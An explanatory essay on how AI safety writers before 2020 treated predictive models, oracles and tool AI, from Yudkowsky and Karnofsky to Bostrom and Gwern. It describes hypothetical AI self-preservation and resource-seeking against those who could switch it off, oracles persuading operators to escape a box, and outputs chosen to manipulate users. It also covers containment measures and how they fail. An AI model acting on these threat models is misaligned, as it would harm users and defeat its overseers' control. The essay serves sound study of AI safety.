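# How AI safety writers before 2020 treated predictive and self-supervised models

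## What a predictive model is, and three claims made about it

AI safety is the study of how artificial intelligence could do serious harm and how to prevent it. Before 2020, writers in the field focused mostly on machines that pursue goals. From about 2008, a smaller body of work dealt with machines that only predict or answer questions. At first these machines were imaginary, and writers called them oracles or tools. Then in 2019 OpenAI released GPT-2, a program that continues whatever text it receives, and a few safety writers began to write about systems of that kind. Developers have since built the most capable AI systems on programs like GPT-2, and critics have asked why the safety field wrote so little about such programs beforehand. One possible answer is that safety writers thought prediction was harmless. That answer covers several different beliefs, and it is hard to assess without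 knowing how a predictor learns.

### Learning to predict

A predictive model, or predictor, is a system trained only to predict what comes next, or what is missing, in some data. The usual method is self-supervised learning, in which part of the data is hidden and the model fills it in from the rest. *Self-supervised learning* (2021), by Yann LeCun and Ishan Misra of Facebook AI, gives the example "The (blank) chases the (blank) in the savanna". A model that fills those blanks well has learned that lions chase wildebeest in the savanna, while cats chase mice in kitchens. Nobody has to label the data, because the hidden words are the correct answers. The method suits text particularly well because a vocabulary is finite, so a model can score every word in it, whereas no model can score every possible next frame of a video.

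A language model is a predictor of text. The GPT kind reads from left to right in tokens (words or pieces of words) and at each position puts out a probability for every token in its vocabulary. Training then needs a number for how bad those probabilities were. Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, a widely used textbook, give the standard one, the log loss:

loss = − Σ log p(token | preceding tokens)

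The sum runs over all the tokens in the text. Suppose the text is "The dog chased the cat" and the model gives the right tokens these (invented) probabilities:

| Token | Probability given to it | −log (natural) |
|---|---|---|
| The | 0.20 | 1.61 |
| dog | 0.05 | 3.00 |
| chased | 0.10 | 2.30 |
| the | 0.50 | 0.69 |
| cat | 0.25 | 1.39 |

The loss is 8.99. The five probabilities multiply to 1 in 8,000, and −log(1/8,000) is also 8.99, so the loss measures how improbable the whole sentence was under the model. If training raises "cat" from 0.25 to 0.50, the loss drops to 8.29. Jurafsky and Martin divide the sum by the number of tokens, which gives an average of 1.80 here and does not change which model scores best on a given text.

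After each batch of text, an algorithm called gradient descent shifts the model's internal numbers (its weights) slightly in the direction that would have reduced the loss. Average log loss is lowest when the model's probabilities match the actual frequencies. If "cat" follows "The dog chased the" in a quarter of all cases, the model does best by giving "cat" a probability of exactly 0.25. The loss does not depend on whether cats ought to be chased, or on what a person might do after reading the sentence.

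To generate text with the same model, a program picks a token according to the probabilities, appends it to the text, and repeats the process with the longer text. Developers today usually train the model further after the predictive stage. Jurafsky and Martin describe two more stages, in which the model learns first from examples of instructions with good responses and then, often through reinforcement learning, from people's preferences between pairs of answers. A language model that has been through only the predictive stage is called a base model, and the early safety arguments about predictors apply most directly to these models.

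### Predicting a move and choosing a move

Reinforcement learning (RL) has a different objective. The system acts, the world responds, a numerical reward arrives, and training adjusts the system so as to raise

E[r₁ + r₂ + … + r_T],

the expected total reward over a whole run of T steps. The expectation depends on the system's own actions, since those actions help to determine which situations come up next. An early action can therefore earn credit for a reward that arrives much later, as when a chess player gives up a queen to force mate five moves on.

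Researchers have trained very similar chess networks on both objectives. *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg, 2020) distinguishes two questions: what move should be played, and what move will a human play? Suppose, again with invented numbers, that a beginner in some position takes a pawn 60% of the time and makes a sound retreat 40% of the time, and wins one game in ten after taking the pawn and seven in ten after retreating. The best possible predictor assigns 0.6 to taking the pawn and 0.4 to the retreat, for an average loss of 0.67. A predictor that favored the better move by assigning 0.9 to the retreat would have an average loss of 1.42. A system trained for reward, with a reward of 1 for a win, would retreat every time, because its expected reward is 0.7 for retreating and 0.1 for taking the pawn.

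Real networks differ in this way. Leela Chess Zero, an open-source engine, learned to win by playing against itself. McIlroy-Young and Kleinberg trained the same kind of network on human games instead, using 12 million for each band of player skill. Their models, named Maia, matched the human's actual move up to 52.9% of the time, compared with 46% for the best version of Leela and 41% for the conventional engine Stockfish, though both play far better chess than the people whose moves were being predicted. Maia was also nearly always better than Leela at predicting blunders. Search, the explicit calculation of possible continuations, is central to Leela's strength, but it made Maia's predictions 5 to 10 percentage points less accurate.

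Look-ahead can help a predictor, depending on whom it predicts. In *Matilda*, Carlson (2026) studied fast games by players rated above 3000, who calculate a great deal. Adding Stockfish's search to a later Maia model raised its accuracy on those games from 60.1% to 66.1%. Predicting a good planner may therefore require some planning. That planning is still used to improve the forecast, and the log loss does not reward a forecast for its effect on the game.

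A predictor of strong play can also become a strong player. *Chessformer* (Monroe, Eilender and colleagues, 2026) uses one network design for both prediction and play. One version predicts human moves with 57.1% accuracy. The other learned to predict the moves that Leela's search had chosen in a stored collection of self-play games, and it added more than 100 points to the Leela engine's rating, enough for victories over Stockfish in several tournaments. This second network played no games during its own training. It became strong by learning to predict the output of a system that earlier training had pushed towards winning.

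### Agents, and why they worried people

Safety writers usually use "agent" to mean a system that chooses actions for their expected effects on the world. The chess engine Leela, with its search, is an agent, although its world is only a chessboard. Reinforcement learning (RL) is the most obvious way to produce agents, since its objective scores actions by their consequences.

The concern about agents rests largely on an argument known as instrumental convergence. An agent with almost any long-range goal, such as proving theorems or running a shipping company, will do better at it if it keeps operating, if it has more money and computing power, and if other people cannot easily obstruct it. A capable planner will discover this because it is a fact about the world. So agents with very different final goals would tend to seek resources, self-preservation and influence, including influence over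 whoever might switch them off. Similarly, keeping the queen usually helps a chess player, whatever the plan of attack.

The argument for instrumental convergence applies only if a system picks actions by their consequences and those actions can affect enough of the world to matter. Leela does not try to acquire more computers, because its actions are chess moves and its model of the world does not include computers. For a predictor, the first condition is in doubt. If the system does not select its outputs for their effects at all, the argument does not apply.

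### Whether outputs affect later inputs

The inference from "trained on log loss" to "does not select outputs for their effects" depends on where the training data come from. In fixed-data training, developers choose the data in advance. Ordinary language-model training works this way at every token. Jurafsky and Martin describe teacher forcing, in which the training program discards the model's prediction for each word and supplies the true word before the model predicts the next one. A bad guess about "dog" therefore doesn't affect the text that follows. Maia's training data were also fixed, since people had finished all the games before the network was trained on any of them.

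In interactive training, the model's outputs affect the data it sees next. Self-play is the clearest example. A predictor's outputs can also affect its later training data, with no change in its loss function. This happens if a traffic service publishes forecasts, drivers change their routes in response, and the service retrains its model every night on the resulting traffic. Something similar can happen slowly to language models if developers collect their next training set from a web that already contains text from the previous model.

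Byrnes (2019), in *Self-Supervised Learning and AGI Safety*, used the distinction to answer the common worry that a system built to predict well would try to obtain data that are easy to predict, by threats or manipulation if necessary. (AGI is artificial general intelligence, a system with roughly the full range of human mental abilities.) He replied that when a prediction is wrong, gradient descent makes the model more likely to have got that past item right. If the developers have fixed the data and their order beforehand, a habit of seeking easier data gains nothing, and later updates are as likely to erase it as to keep it. He later added a note that he had become less confident of this. The argument establishes only that training on fixed data gives no direct reward for steering towards easier data. It leaves open what else a very capable model might develop as a by-product of learning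 to predict. Even the claim about reward is weaker for interactive training, where much depends on whether the training procedure credits an output for making later data easier to predict.

### Three claims that people run together

When someone describes a system as "only a predictor", they may mean any of the following:

1. **No planning.** A predictor does not plan to affect the world.
2. **No harm.** A predictor's outputs cannot do serious harm.
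3. **No route.** Prediction is not a way to get to powerful AI.

These are independent, in that a person can consistently hold any one and reject the other two.

A model that has learned from a large chemistry library and continues any text accurately would complete a procedure for making a nerve agent if someone typed the opening. The model would have no plan, and its developers may have used only fixed data, so the no-planning claim would be true of it, yet people could die. If such a model could also finish a research paper that nobody has written yet, the no-route claim looks doubtful too. Byrnes took roughly this position in 2019. He thought that self-supervised learning might well lead to AGI, and that under certain constraints the resulting system would not plan towards effects in the real world. He said that such planning was the worst thing that could go wrong, but not the only one.

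Suppose a chess website has a feature that guesses each user's next move and displays the guess. The site retrains the feature every night on that day's games, with a procedure that rewards accuracy over the following month. The feature might learn to display moves that lead users into simple, predictable positions. The no-planning claim would then fail, since the system selects its outputs for their later effects, but the worst result would be duller games. Someone could accept this, expect prediction on a larger scale to produce general intelligence one day, and still hold the no-harm claim. Their reason would be that harm depends on what the outputs can affect, and that developers can limit this.

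An example with news headlines instead of chess moves shows how someone could hold only the no-route claim. A model predicts which headline readers will click, an editor prints the one it ranks highest, and training credits the model with clicks over the following year. The model could learn to build up an anxious readership that clicks predictably, and seriously damage a country's politics in the process. Someone could believe all of that and still be sure that no amount of headline prediction will produce a scientist.

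People tend to move from one claim to another, and each move needs an extra premise. Richard Sutton, one of the founders of reinforcement learning, did this in a 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel (*Richard Sutton*). He made the no-planning claim when he denied that predicting the next token is a goal: "Tokens come at you, and if you predict them, you don't influence them." To get from there to the no-route claim, that language models are the wrong starting point, he needed his definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals. Patel objected that developers had already added reinforcement learning to language models and reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. Sutton answered that mathematics is closer to computation and planning than to learning how the physical world behaves.

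Part of their disagreement is over how much a predictor of text learns about anything besides text. Jurafsky and Martin point out that a model has to get "The square root of 4 is 2" right to lower its loss, and Byrnes argued more generally that better prediction requires better understanding. Sutton thinks such a model learns what a person would say, not what will happen. The other part is over what "route" means. Byrnes considered AGI from self-supervised learning alone, while LeCun and Misra made the weaker claim that self-supervised learning was one step among many toward human-level intelligence. A researcher who doubts that prediction is sufficient still has good reason to study language models if developers are going to build on prediction.

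The no-harm claim follows from the no-planning claim if one assumes that all serious danger from AI comes from systems that plan. Writers in a field preoccupied with instrumental convergence can easily make this assumption without stating it.

Whether safety researchers neglected language models because of their view of prediction therefore depends on which view they had. Someone who believed the no-route claim would have ignored language models because they expected powerful AI to come from elsewhere. If they were wrong, their mistake was in forecasting technology. Someone who believed the no-harm claim would have ignored language models even while expecting them to become powerful, which is a worse mistake. The no-planning claim alone gives no reason for neglect and, if anything, is a reason to work on predictors, since they may be the safer way to build something powerful.

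## 2008 to 2014: question-answering machines described as agents

The safety writers who first discussed question-answering machines at length mostly rejected the no-planning claim, because they doubted that a superintelligence, a machine far better than people at almost every mental task, could answer questions without pursuing goals. *Oracle AI*, a wiki page on LessWrong, the discussion site that hosted much of the debate, credits the name "oracle" to Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford. The page describes the oracle as a solution that people regularly propose to the problem of Friendly AI, Eliezer Yudkowsky's term for a superintelligence whose goals are good for people. Yudkowsky worked at the Singularity Institute, a small research charity in California.

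### Why an oracle would need goals

In August 2008 Yudkowsky answered the proposal in a blog post, *Dreams of Friendliness*. People kept telling him that an AI that only answers questions would have no goals, so nobody would need to make it Friendly. He began by arguing that good answers are rare. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words (the numbers here are only an illustration), there are 10⁴⁰ possible ten-word answers, and hardly any of them correctly answers a given hard question. A machine that regularly finds a correct answer must have some way of finding it. Yudkowsky called anything that reliably hits such small targets an optimisation process, and measured its power by how small a target it can hit.

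Yudkowsky argued that such a machine would have to plan how to acquire knowledge, distil its data, pick out an answer, and improve its own source code until it was intelligent enough to answer well. These subgoals would follow from the goal of answering questions, which is close to instrumental convergence applied to an oracle. He concluded that a process this powerful would be frightening if it did not share human values, even if its only goal was to answer questions. One failure he imagined was a universe tiled with tiny users who ask tiny questions that are easy to answer.

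He thought people overlook this because answering does not feel like pursuing a goal. If someone asks you the time and you say "7:30", you are not aware of wanting anything. Yet you could answer only because you have a working brain, a watch you bought, and the ability to turn your head, which you learned as an infant.

In the post, Yudkowsky also rejected two ways of containing an oracle. The first is to lock it in a box, so that it can affect the world only by talking to its operators. He replied that people can be persuaded, and that a superintelligence would be more persuasive than any human. The second is to assign infinite negative utility to any effect the oracle has except through its answers. (A utility function assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible.) But a spinning hard drive exerts a small gravitational pull on everything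 around it, so every possible action would score minus infinity, and the rule could not rank them.

Yudkowsky argued that getting an oracle to answer questions "the way the programmers meant them" was itself a large Friendly AI problem, though he did not say an oracle was impossible. In the comments he added that he reconsidered the idea every year or so, because Bostrom thought it might be important, and asked himself how much safety it would provide. He thought a safe version would need all the same theory as Friendly AI and should be called a Friendly Oracle AI. Another commenter pointed out that even a Friendly Oracle AI might tell someone how to take over the world.

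### Restrictions on an oracle

Bostrom and two Oxford colleagues, Stuart Armstrong and Anders Sandberg, wrote the first long academic treatment of the idea, *Thinking inside the box* (2012). They define an oracle as an AI that does not act in the world except by answering questions. They studied this narrower kind of AI because the general problem of controlling a superintelligence with possibly flawed goals had proved harder than expected.

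The paper proposes an architecture for an oracle and examines ways to control it. One is to isolate the hardware physically so that only answers get out. This doesn't stop the oracle from manipulating the people who read its answers, which the paper treats as a separate danger. Another method is to restrict the questions, since some are safer to ask than others. A third, utility indifference, adjusts the machine's utility function so that it gains nothing by causing or preventing some event, such as its own shutdown. The paper concludes that an oracle might be safer than an unrestricted AI but would still be potentially dangerous.

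These precautions make most sense for a machine that would do something else if it could. A pocket calculator, for example, does not need to be made indifferent to being switched off. In the same year, Holden Karnofsky challenged the Singularity Institute on whether a very capable question-answerer would be like the calculator in this respect.

### Karnofsky's tool

Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, was assessing the Singularity Institute as a possible recipient of donations. He had already tried out his main idea in a phone call and emails with Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who took the institute's concerns seriously. The published exchange, Karnofsky and Tallinn (2011), is in some ways more revealing than the essay that followed.

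Karnofsky began with arithmetic. Once people knew how to make a machine calculate, machines overtook them almost at once, without rewriting their own code. He suggested that the same could happen with prediction if researchers worked out how people turn data into forecasts and ran that procedure on better hardware. He wrote out the resulting program, which in mathematical notation is

a* = argmax U(predict(a, D)), followed by report(a*).

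Here D is a fixed body of data and a is any action from a fixed list. The program predicts the outcome of each action, scores it by a function U built from the user's request, and reports the action with the highest score but does not carry it out. Karnofsky thought that only the predict function needed abilities beyond those of people and computers in 2011.

Tallinn replied that "predict" was exactly the part that worried him, and called it a rug under which one could sweep every problem. He also thought it hard to define a class of AI without goals, because an oracle might have an implicit one, such as maximising the probability that its answer is true. He doubted that the arrangement would stay safe, because someone could write a trivial "master" program that repeatedly asked the oracle which packets to send over the internet to reduce the oxygen in the atmosphere, and then sent them.

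Karnofsky agreed that his machine would be "enormously dangerous", because it would help its user get whatever they wanted. He was more worried about a person using it to gain control of the world than about a master program. He expected the first artificial general intelligence to take this form. Tallinn thought the chance of this happening without side effects or conversion into another kind of AI was below 10%, and probably below 1%.

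In May 2012 Karnofsky published *Thoughts on the Singularity Institute*. The essay's length made the discussion hard to follow, so a reader proposed a separate post for each objection and reposted the second as *Holden Karnofsky’s Singularity Institute Objection 2*. It says that the institute had neglected a distinction between tools and agents. Google Maps compares possible routes, scores them on things like distance and traffic, and displays the best one. If you dislike the route you can change the settings or ignore it. Karnofsky described the difference between this and an agent as a difference between two programs:

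- **Tool:** (1) calculate which action would maximise some parameter P, given the existing data; (2) show the user this action, its likely effects, and other actions that score well.
- **Agent:** (1) make the same calculation; (2) carry out the action.

He argued that nearly all software can run as a tool. IBM's quiz computer Watson spoke its answers on the television show *Jeopardy!*, but could instead have displayed its top candidates with their scores. He thought the tool should be "our default picture of how AGI will work", and that it would be far safer than an agent. He also argued that a general tool could help people solve the Friendliness problem, which would make the institute's earlier work unnecessary.

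Karnofsky insisted that tools were different from oracles. The oracles he had read about were either unfriendly agents locked in a box or agents with a carefully designed utility function that made them "wish" to answer helpfully. A tool, as he described it, had no utility function driving its behaviour as a whole. It might misunderstand a question and rank the wrong option first, but it had no reason to trick anyone.

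Karnofsky expected three replies. The first was that any AGI would come from a program rewriting itself, and that this would inevitably produce an agent. He disputed both steps, and thought self-improvement could stop after a set number of rounds and yield a new tool. The second was that a tool needs to collect data, which is already a kind of action. He answered that his tool would treat its data as fixed, and if it needed more, it could tell the user what to collect and why. The third was that people racing for power would choose agents. He granted that they might, but saw no reason to expect such people to slow down for Friendliness theory.

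He was most bothered by how little the institute had published on the subject. He thought *Dreams of Friendliness* was vague and did not answer the comparison with ordinary software. He made a similar complaint about *Thinking inside the box*, which he read as assuming that an oracle was "an agent trapped in a box".

### Yudkowsky's reply

Yudkowsky replied the following month, and he called Karnofsky's proposal a "non-self-modifying planning Oracle". He made four points.

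The first was that a tool would need most of the same safety work. Whether it acts or advises, a general AI has to model the world and identify the user within that model, and someone has to check that the mathematics does what its designers think it does. He compared the claim that Friendly AI specialists could work only on agents to the claim that an expert in optimising sales of oranges could not help a company that sells bananas. He granted that giving up self-modification would remove one part of the work.

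Yudkowsky's second point was that the tool seemed simple because it was described in English. Karnofsky's program checks every possible action, which no real planner can do. Yudkowsky said that if he were designing Google Maps, he would start with a method such as A* search, which extends the most promising partial routes first. He added that faster versions are not guaranteed to find the best route. For general problems, the machine's answer would depend on both the user's wishes and which solutions its search could find easily.

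He also doubted that running a human predictive procedure on faster hardware would be enough. Mathematicians and programmers took about thirty years, and had to invent new algorithms, to show that any position of a Rubik's Cube can be solved in at most 20 moves. A machine that outdid them would have to do original research and write its own programs. Karnofsky's sketch left out how the tool understands what the user wants, models the world, plans, and explains the result.

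The explanation may be the hardest of these. If the chess computer Deep Blue tells you to move a pawn and you ask why, the true answer is a tree of billions of possible continuations. If a tool proposes a DNA sequence that will produce a cancer-curing protein, biologists may be unable to verify that the protein will fold as predicted. The designers could require the plan to be understandable, but then they have to define understanding. In an example Yudkowsky borrowed from a commenter, a patient asks for the cheapest way to get rid of a disease, and the machine tells him he will certainly die of it soon. He kills himself in despair, so the disease is gone at no cost and the forecast of an early death was accurate.

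Third, he rejected the charge that the institute had been negligent in not discussing Tool AI, arguing that it had not been the obvious solution to John McCarthy or Marvin Minsky, two founders of AI research, or to the science fiction writer Isaac Asimov. He added that much software does not advise anyone. A car adjusts its own fuel mixture, and trading programs place orders faster than a person could approve them.

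Yudkowsky's last point was that choosing between these designs is a job for specialists. He admitted that he had made little progress on specifying what is gained when a person approves a machine's suggestion, the question on which Karnofsky's case depended. He did not rule out that a tool was the best design, and elsewhere in the discussion he would not entirely deny that it would be safer. He makes a stronger case that tools would be hard to build well than that they would turn out to be agents.

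Karnofsky then tried to make the question more precise with AIXI, the computer scientist Marcus Hutter's mathematical definition of an ideal reward-seeking agent. AIXI contains a predictor that combines forecasts of the next observation from a vast set of programs that could have produced the observations so far. Karnofsky asked whether an efficient approximation could run as a tool. Yudkowsky answered that the forecasts concern only future sensory input. One program might represent the world as atoms and another in some way that nobody would recognise, so a user could not simply ask what would happen to people. Karnofsky replied that Google Maps does not think as he does either, yet its developers had built an interface he could use. Yudkowsky thought Google Maps was far too simple for the comparison. The winning entry for the Netflix Prize, a contest to predict film ratings, blended 107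 algorithms, and he said its predictions would be much harder to explain.

This was the closest the exchange came to discussing a system that only predicts the next item in a sequence. Yudkowsky's objection was about interpreting the predictions, and he did not say that the predictor would have goals. The objection is weaker against a language model, because people can question it in words and it answers in sentences, though they still have to judge whether those sentences are true.

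### What "oracle" had meant

Many readers thought Karnofsky had misunderstood the word "oracle". One commenter, citing Armstrong's writing and a 2007 email by Yudkowsky, said it had always meant an AI with a utility function for answering questions, and that locking an AI in a box was a separate idea. On this account, Karnofsky had mistaken a method of containment for a type of machine, and his "different interpretation" of the oracle was the standard one.

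Another commenter replied that Karnofsky knew of both meanings and was proposing something else, a general AI with no utility function. That is the better reading of his essay, which contrasts the tool with both kinds of oracle. So the dispute over the word's history left his main question open. Another participant tried to settle it by definition, arguing that a program that solves only route-finding problems is narrow AI, while one that solves general problems is an oracle because its algorithm must have the goal of finding the best action. But by that standard the routine that picks the shortest route in Google Maps also has a goal, and nobody was worried about that routine.

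### Does planning an answer require wanting anything?

A system that plans needs some criterion for preferring one plan to another. The dispute turns on what the system applies the criterion to.

Suppose two machines have the same medical knowledge and the same ability to predict people, and a patient asks each for the cheapest cure. The first ranks treatments. It finds that drugs would cost less than surgery and displays that answer in a fixed format. The second ranks possible messages to the patient by how cheaply the disease would disappear after he reads them. The message that drives him to suicide scores best, because it costs nothing. The second machine is an agent whose actions are messages. It chooses what to say for its effects on the world, so the argument from instrumental convergence can begin to apply to it.

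The first machine is a planner in Karnofsky's sense, and people could in principle build it. Its ranking might still include a terrible option, such as withholding treatment until the patient dies, but the patient would see that option and reject it. So Yudkowsky moved too quickly in 2008 from the need for optimisation to the need for goals. In his own example, a watch gives the right time because watchmakers worked hard on its design, but the watch has no goals. Similarly, gradient descent did a lot of optimising to produce Maia, a network that predicts human chess moves. Maia makes each prediction with a fixed calculation, and doesn't decide what to find out or how to influence the game.

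Karnofsky's position has its own weak points. His tool must produce a "user-friendly" summary, so its designers have to decide what makes one summary better than another. If they score summaries by how users respond, they have started to build the second machine. One commenter in the discussion argued that this would happen only if somebody programmed it deliberately, because an ordinary tool would work out its answer separately from how to present it. Another replied that a general predictor would model its own outputs as part of the world and might take their effects into account by default. Readers also mentioned the remedy of asking for the forecast that would be correct if nobody saw it, which Armstrong later developed as the counterfactual oracle.

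The separation is harder to defend when the questions are hard. Tallinn asked what an oracle would do if someone asked it to settle a famous open problem in mathematics, and what mechanism would guarantee that its attempts had no harmful side effects. Karnofsky could answer that the machine works on fixed data with fixed hardware and then stops, but this restriction also limits what the machine can find out. If a problem calls for new experiments, people must carry them out, and a rival who lets the machine run them will go faster. Karnofsky's comparison with ordinary software is weak evidence on this point, because no software in 2012 did research of that kind.

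To plan an answer, a system needs a criterion, but not the kind of goal that made agents worrying. The criterion becomes that kind of goal when the system applies it to the effects of its own outputs or of its own search for information. Yudkowsky had good reasons to expect that designers would be tempted to build systems that do this, but he had not shown that a question-answering system must do it.

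### Bostrom's four types

The tenth chapter of Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) compares the options. Tallinn had described three of them to Karnofsky in May 2011, while the book was in preparation. The published version also discusses tools.

| Type | What it does |
|---|---|
| Oracle | Answers questions |
| Genie | Carries out a command, then waits for the next |
| Sovereign | Operates in the world under an open-ended mandate |
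| Tool | Performs a function, without being designed to pursue goals |

*Superintelligence 15*, a post for an online reading group on the book, treats oracles, genies and sovereigns together, as the chapter does. Bostrom thought that they differed less in what they could achieve than in how people might control them. An oracle that is asked for a plan can give its owner much of what a genie would. A genie that carries out commands sensibly has to understand what its owner intends, which brings it close to a sovereign. An oracle is the easiest of the three to confine, but its answers could still give great power to whoever controls it.

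Bostrom gave tool AI about five pages, according to the EA Forum's entry on the subject. He agreed that ordinary software is not an agent. But its programmers understand the task and write out how to do it. To get general intelligence, programmers would probably have to specify what counts as success and let the machine search for a way to achieve it. He saw two places where this approach could be dangerous.

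One danger is that the search may find a solution that meets the criterion in a way nobody intended. Bostrom's example is an experiment in which an evolutionary search had to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a repeating signal, without the usual components. The successful circuit worked as a radio receiver and picked up signals from nearby computers. The other danger is that a sufficiently powerful search might plan its own conduct, and its plans might include getting more computing power. Bostrom thought that if tools were likely to turn into agents by accident in this way, it might be better to build agents on purpose.

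*Superintelligence 16*, the reading group's post on this part of the chapter, interpreted Bostrom as saying that a strong enough search process is more or less a goal. It asked whether the two really are the same and gave a reason to doubt it. Someone who runs a constraint solver, a general program for finding values that satisfy a set of conditions, can be fairly sure that no agent will emerge during the search, and can look inside the solver if unsure.

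Bostrom's account improves on the 2008 argument because it locates the source of the trouble in the machine's search process. His oscillator example shows that a search can find an unexpected solution to a problem people set, but neither the circuit nor the search that found it tried to get more resources. In 2014, the idea that a search would begin to plan on its own behalf rested on theory.

### What they believed, and which machines they meant

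None of these writers accepted the no-harm claim. Yudkowsky, Tallinn and Bostrom thought that a powerful question-answerer might act on goals of its own, and Armstrong and Sandberg listed precautions against that danger. Karnofsky accepted the no-planning claim for tools but still expected a tool to be enormously dangerous in the wrong hands. His warning is easy to forget because "tool" sounds harmless and his essay stresses how much safer a tool would be than an agent.

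Karnofsky also firmly rejected the claim that learning to predict could never lead to general intelligence. He expected the first AGI to be a prediction function with a good interface. Yudkowsky came nearest to accepting the claim when he doubted that a "predictive algorithm" taken from the brain and given more computing power could out-plan humanity, but he was discussing one particular proposal and did not make the general claim.

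No one in these exchanges described a machine that learns by predicting human writing. Yudkowsky's oracle became intelligent by rewriting its own code. Karnofsky's would copy how humans make predictions, which he thought people would work out and program themselves. He found it hard to imagine an AGI emerging from trial and error, since that seemed to need a perfect simulation of the world. Tallinn, restating the proposal, listed "unsupervised learning" with self-improvement and "other interaction with the environment" as things the limited oracle would not do. He may have used "unsupervised learning" to mean learning that nobody oversees. Neither he nor Karnofsky mentioned self-supervised learning on a fixed collection of text, which involves no such interaction.

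In 2008, a commenter on *Dreams of Friendliness* came closer to describing a predictive model. The commenter thought people would probably build a "forecasting oracle" before a question-answering one. It would take in past sense data and predict what it would see next, and framing a question for it would not be trivial. Base models present a similar difficulty, because they continue a text and answer a question only if the text makes an answer the likely continuation. The comment does not mention training on text, and Yudkowsky did not take up the idea in his later writing on tools.

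Language models existed at the time, mostly as components of speech recognition and translation software. In 2011 Karnofsky asked Tallinn whether the institute shouldn't be producing commercial innovations along the way, in "benign areas, such as speech recognition and language translation programs". Karnofsky meant this as a test of the institute's competence. Tallinn answered that he cared about the final result, not commercial by-products. In 2017, research on machine translation produced the type of network that GPT-2 uses.

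Dario Amodei, who later helped lead the development of GPT-2 at OpenAI, was also on that call. He suggested that a company like Google or Facebook might come up with insights that changed everyone's view of what intelligent systems are, and he thought the concepts of friendly and unfriendly AI would most likely not apply to what actually happened. Tallinn doubted that such companies, except possibly Google, would produce anything of the kind. He would look to neuroscientists and AGI start-ups instead.

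## 2015 to early 2019: why agency was expected to come from reinforcement learning

Karnofsky and Yudkowsky had argued about whether anyone could build a safe tool AI. In *Why Tool AIs Want to Be Agent AIs* (2016), the essayist Gwern listed some ways that tools could go wrong, but his main objection was that people would not keep relying on them, because agents would be both more useful and more intelligent.

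Gwern's argument can give even someone who holds only the no-planning claim a reason to ignore predictors. If competitors are going to replace every safe predictor with an agent, its safety is worth little, and a researcher with limited time should study agents. (Gwern has kept revising the essay, and its remarks on GPT-3 and other later work are additions.)

### Slow people in the loop

Gwern's economic argument starts from Amdahl's law, a rule from computer engineering. Speeding up one step of a process helps less and less, because the other steps come to take most of the time. If a person accounts for a share h of the original time, and the machine's part becomes s times faster, the whole process becomes

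1 / (h + (1 − h)/s)

times faster, which can never exceed 1/h. Gwern's example is a trading program whose human overseer causes half the delay in each decision. If the program becomes 100 times faster, the pair trades only 1.98 times faster. A rival who also removes the overseer trades 200 times faster.

People also make mistakes. In "advanced chess", a person and a program play as a team. In the late 1990s, grandmasters chose most of the moves and used the program to catch blunders. Later, the program proposed moves and the person picked among them. By about 2007, according to Gwern, teams were increasingly winning because the person on the other team made an error, sometimes a slip of the mouse. People have since come to do little more than prepare openings.

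Gwern thought customers would push in the same direction, since they want results more than advice. Someone who asks Google Maps for a route wants to reach the destination, and would be happy not to drive. He expected regulation and the fear of rare disasters to slow the change in some areas, but not to remove the pressure for it.

The essay's best evidence is YouTube's recommendation system, which used to choose videos by predicting which one a user would watch next. YouTube then switched to REINFORCE, a reinforcement learning method that takes account of what a recommendation leads to later. In a 2019 talk, the work's lead author called the change YouTube's largest single launch improvement in two years and explained, "We can really lead the users toward a different state". The new system is a real example of the headline predictor imagined earlier, and YouTube adopted it because it worked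 better.

A forum post called *Tools want to become agents* reaches a similar conclusion by considering the advice a tool would give. Suppose someone asks a tool for the best plan within their means. Their most effective resource is the tool, so the best plan is likely to put it to work. The argument is "somewhat weaker", as the post says, because the person can reject the plan, but it does not assume that the tool wants anything.

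Gwern was right about the demand for agents. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, a page on the website of the 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives the same explanation of why AI companies try to make their systems agentic: users want it and "it makes business sense". But the economic argument doesn't show how developers will build agents. A company that wants one might find it cheapest to train a predictor first.

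### Choosing what to learn from

Gwern's second argument was that acting makes a system better even at prediction. He began with a short proof. An agent that does nothing except answer questions is a tool, so every tool is a special case of an agent, and the best agent cannot be worse than the best tool. He attached the condition that the agent has enough data to learn when acting doesn't help. He then went through the choices that can improve a learning system:

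| Where the choice arises | What the system chooses |
|---|---|
| Within one calculation | Which parts of the input to use, and how long to compute |
| During training | Which examples to study next, and how far to adjust its weights |
| In gathering data | Which new items to ask about |
| In design | The structure of the network |
| In the world | Which moves or experiments to try |

A learner that chooses its own data can need far fewer labels. Suppose every point on a line from 0 to 1 has the label A to the left of some unknown boundary and B to the right. A learner that sees labels for random points needs on the order of 1,000 of them to place the boundary within a thousandth. A learner that picks its own points can request the label of the midpoint, discard the half that can't contain the boundary, and repeat. After ten labels it has narrowed the boundary's location to 1/1,024 of the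 line. In general, for an error of ε, the number of labels falls from the order of 1/ε to the order of log(1/ε).

A system that chooses its own actions also meets situations that are missing from its training data. Gwern's main example was AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, which beat the best human players. It first learned to predict human players' moves from stored games, which in his account took it to professional level. Playing against itself then made it superhuman, partly because it met positions that no person had ever reached. Networks trained only on human games can also fail badly against moves so poor that good players never make them. For example, someone can confuse such a network by playing out a hopeless ladder, a long forced chase on the Go board.

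One reason Gwern's proof does not settle the matter is that "action" covers very different things in his list. One of his leading examples is attention, the mechanism that determines which parts of its input a network uses. GPT-2 is built from attention, and it learned where to attend by ordinary gradient descent on the log loss. It therefore makes many choices of the kind Gwern counted, but none of them is a choice about how to affect a reader. The argument for instrumental convergence depends on choices of that second kind, made where they can affect something that matters.

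He made a similar stretch with Google Maps, which he called a "secret agent". Google presumably tests variants on users and keeps those that increase use, so the product is shaped by its effects on people, whatever its designers intended. That is a fair description of Google and its product together, but the routing algorithm itself only ranks routes.

The second reason is that the proof compares the best possible agent with the best possible tool, and developers with a fixed budget can build neither. A system that learns chess from wins and losses receives one result per game, perhaps after eighty moves, while a language model receives a correction at every token. In the current version of the essay, Gwern concedes that "RL is a terrible way to learn anything complex from scratch", but thinks it the least bad way to learn to control something complex. Someone could accept both claims and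 conclude that prediction should come first and reinforcement learning second, which is the order used to train AlphaGo.

In the essay, Gwern described a network that generates text one character at a time, and pointed out that search and reinforcement learning could improve its output. He treated the network as a starting point for building an agent and did not ask what a much larger network might do.

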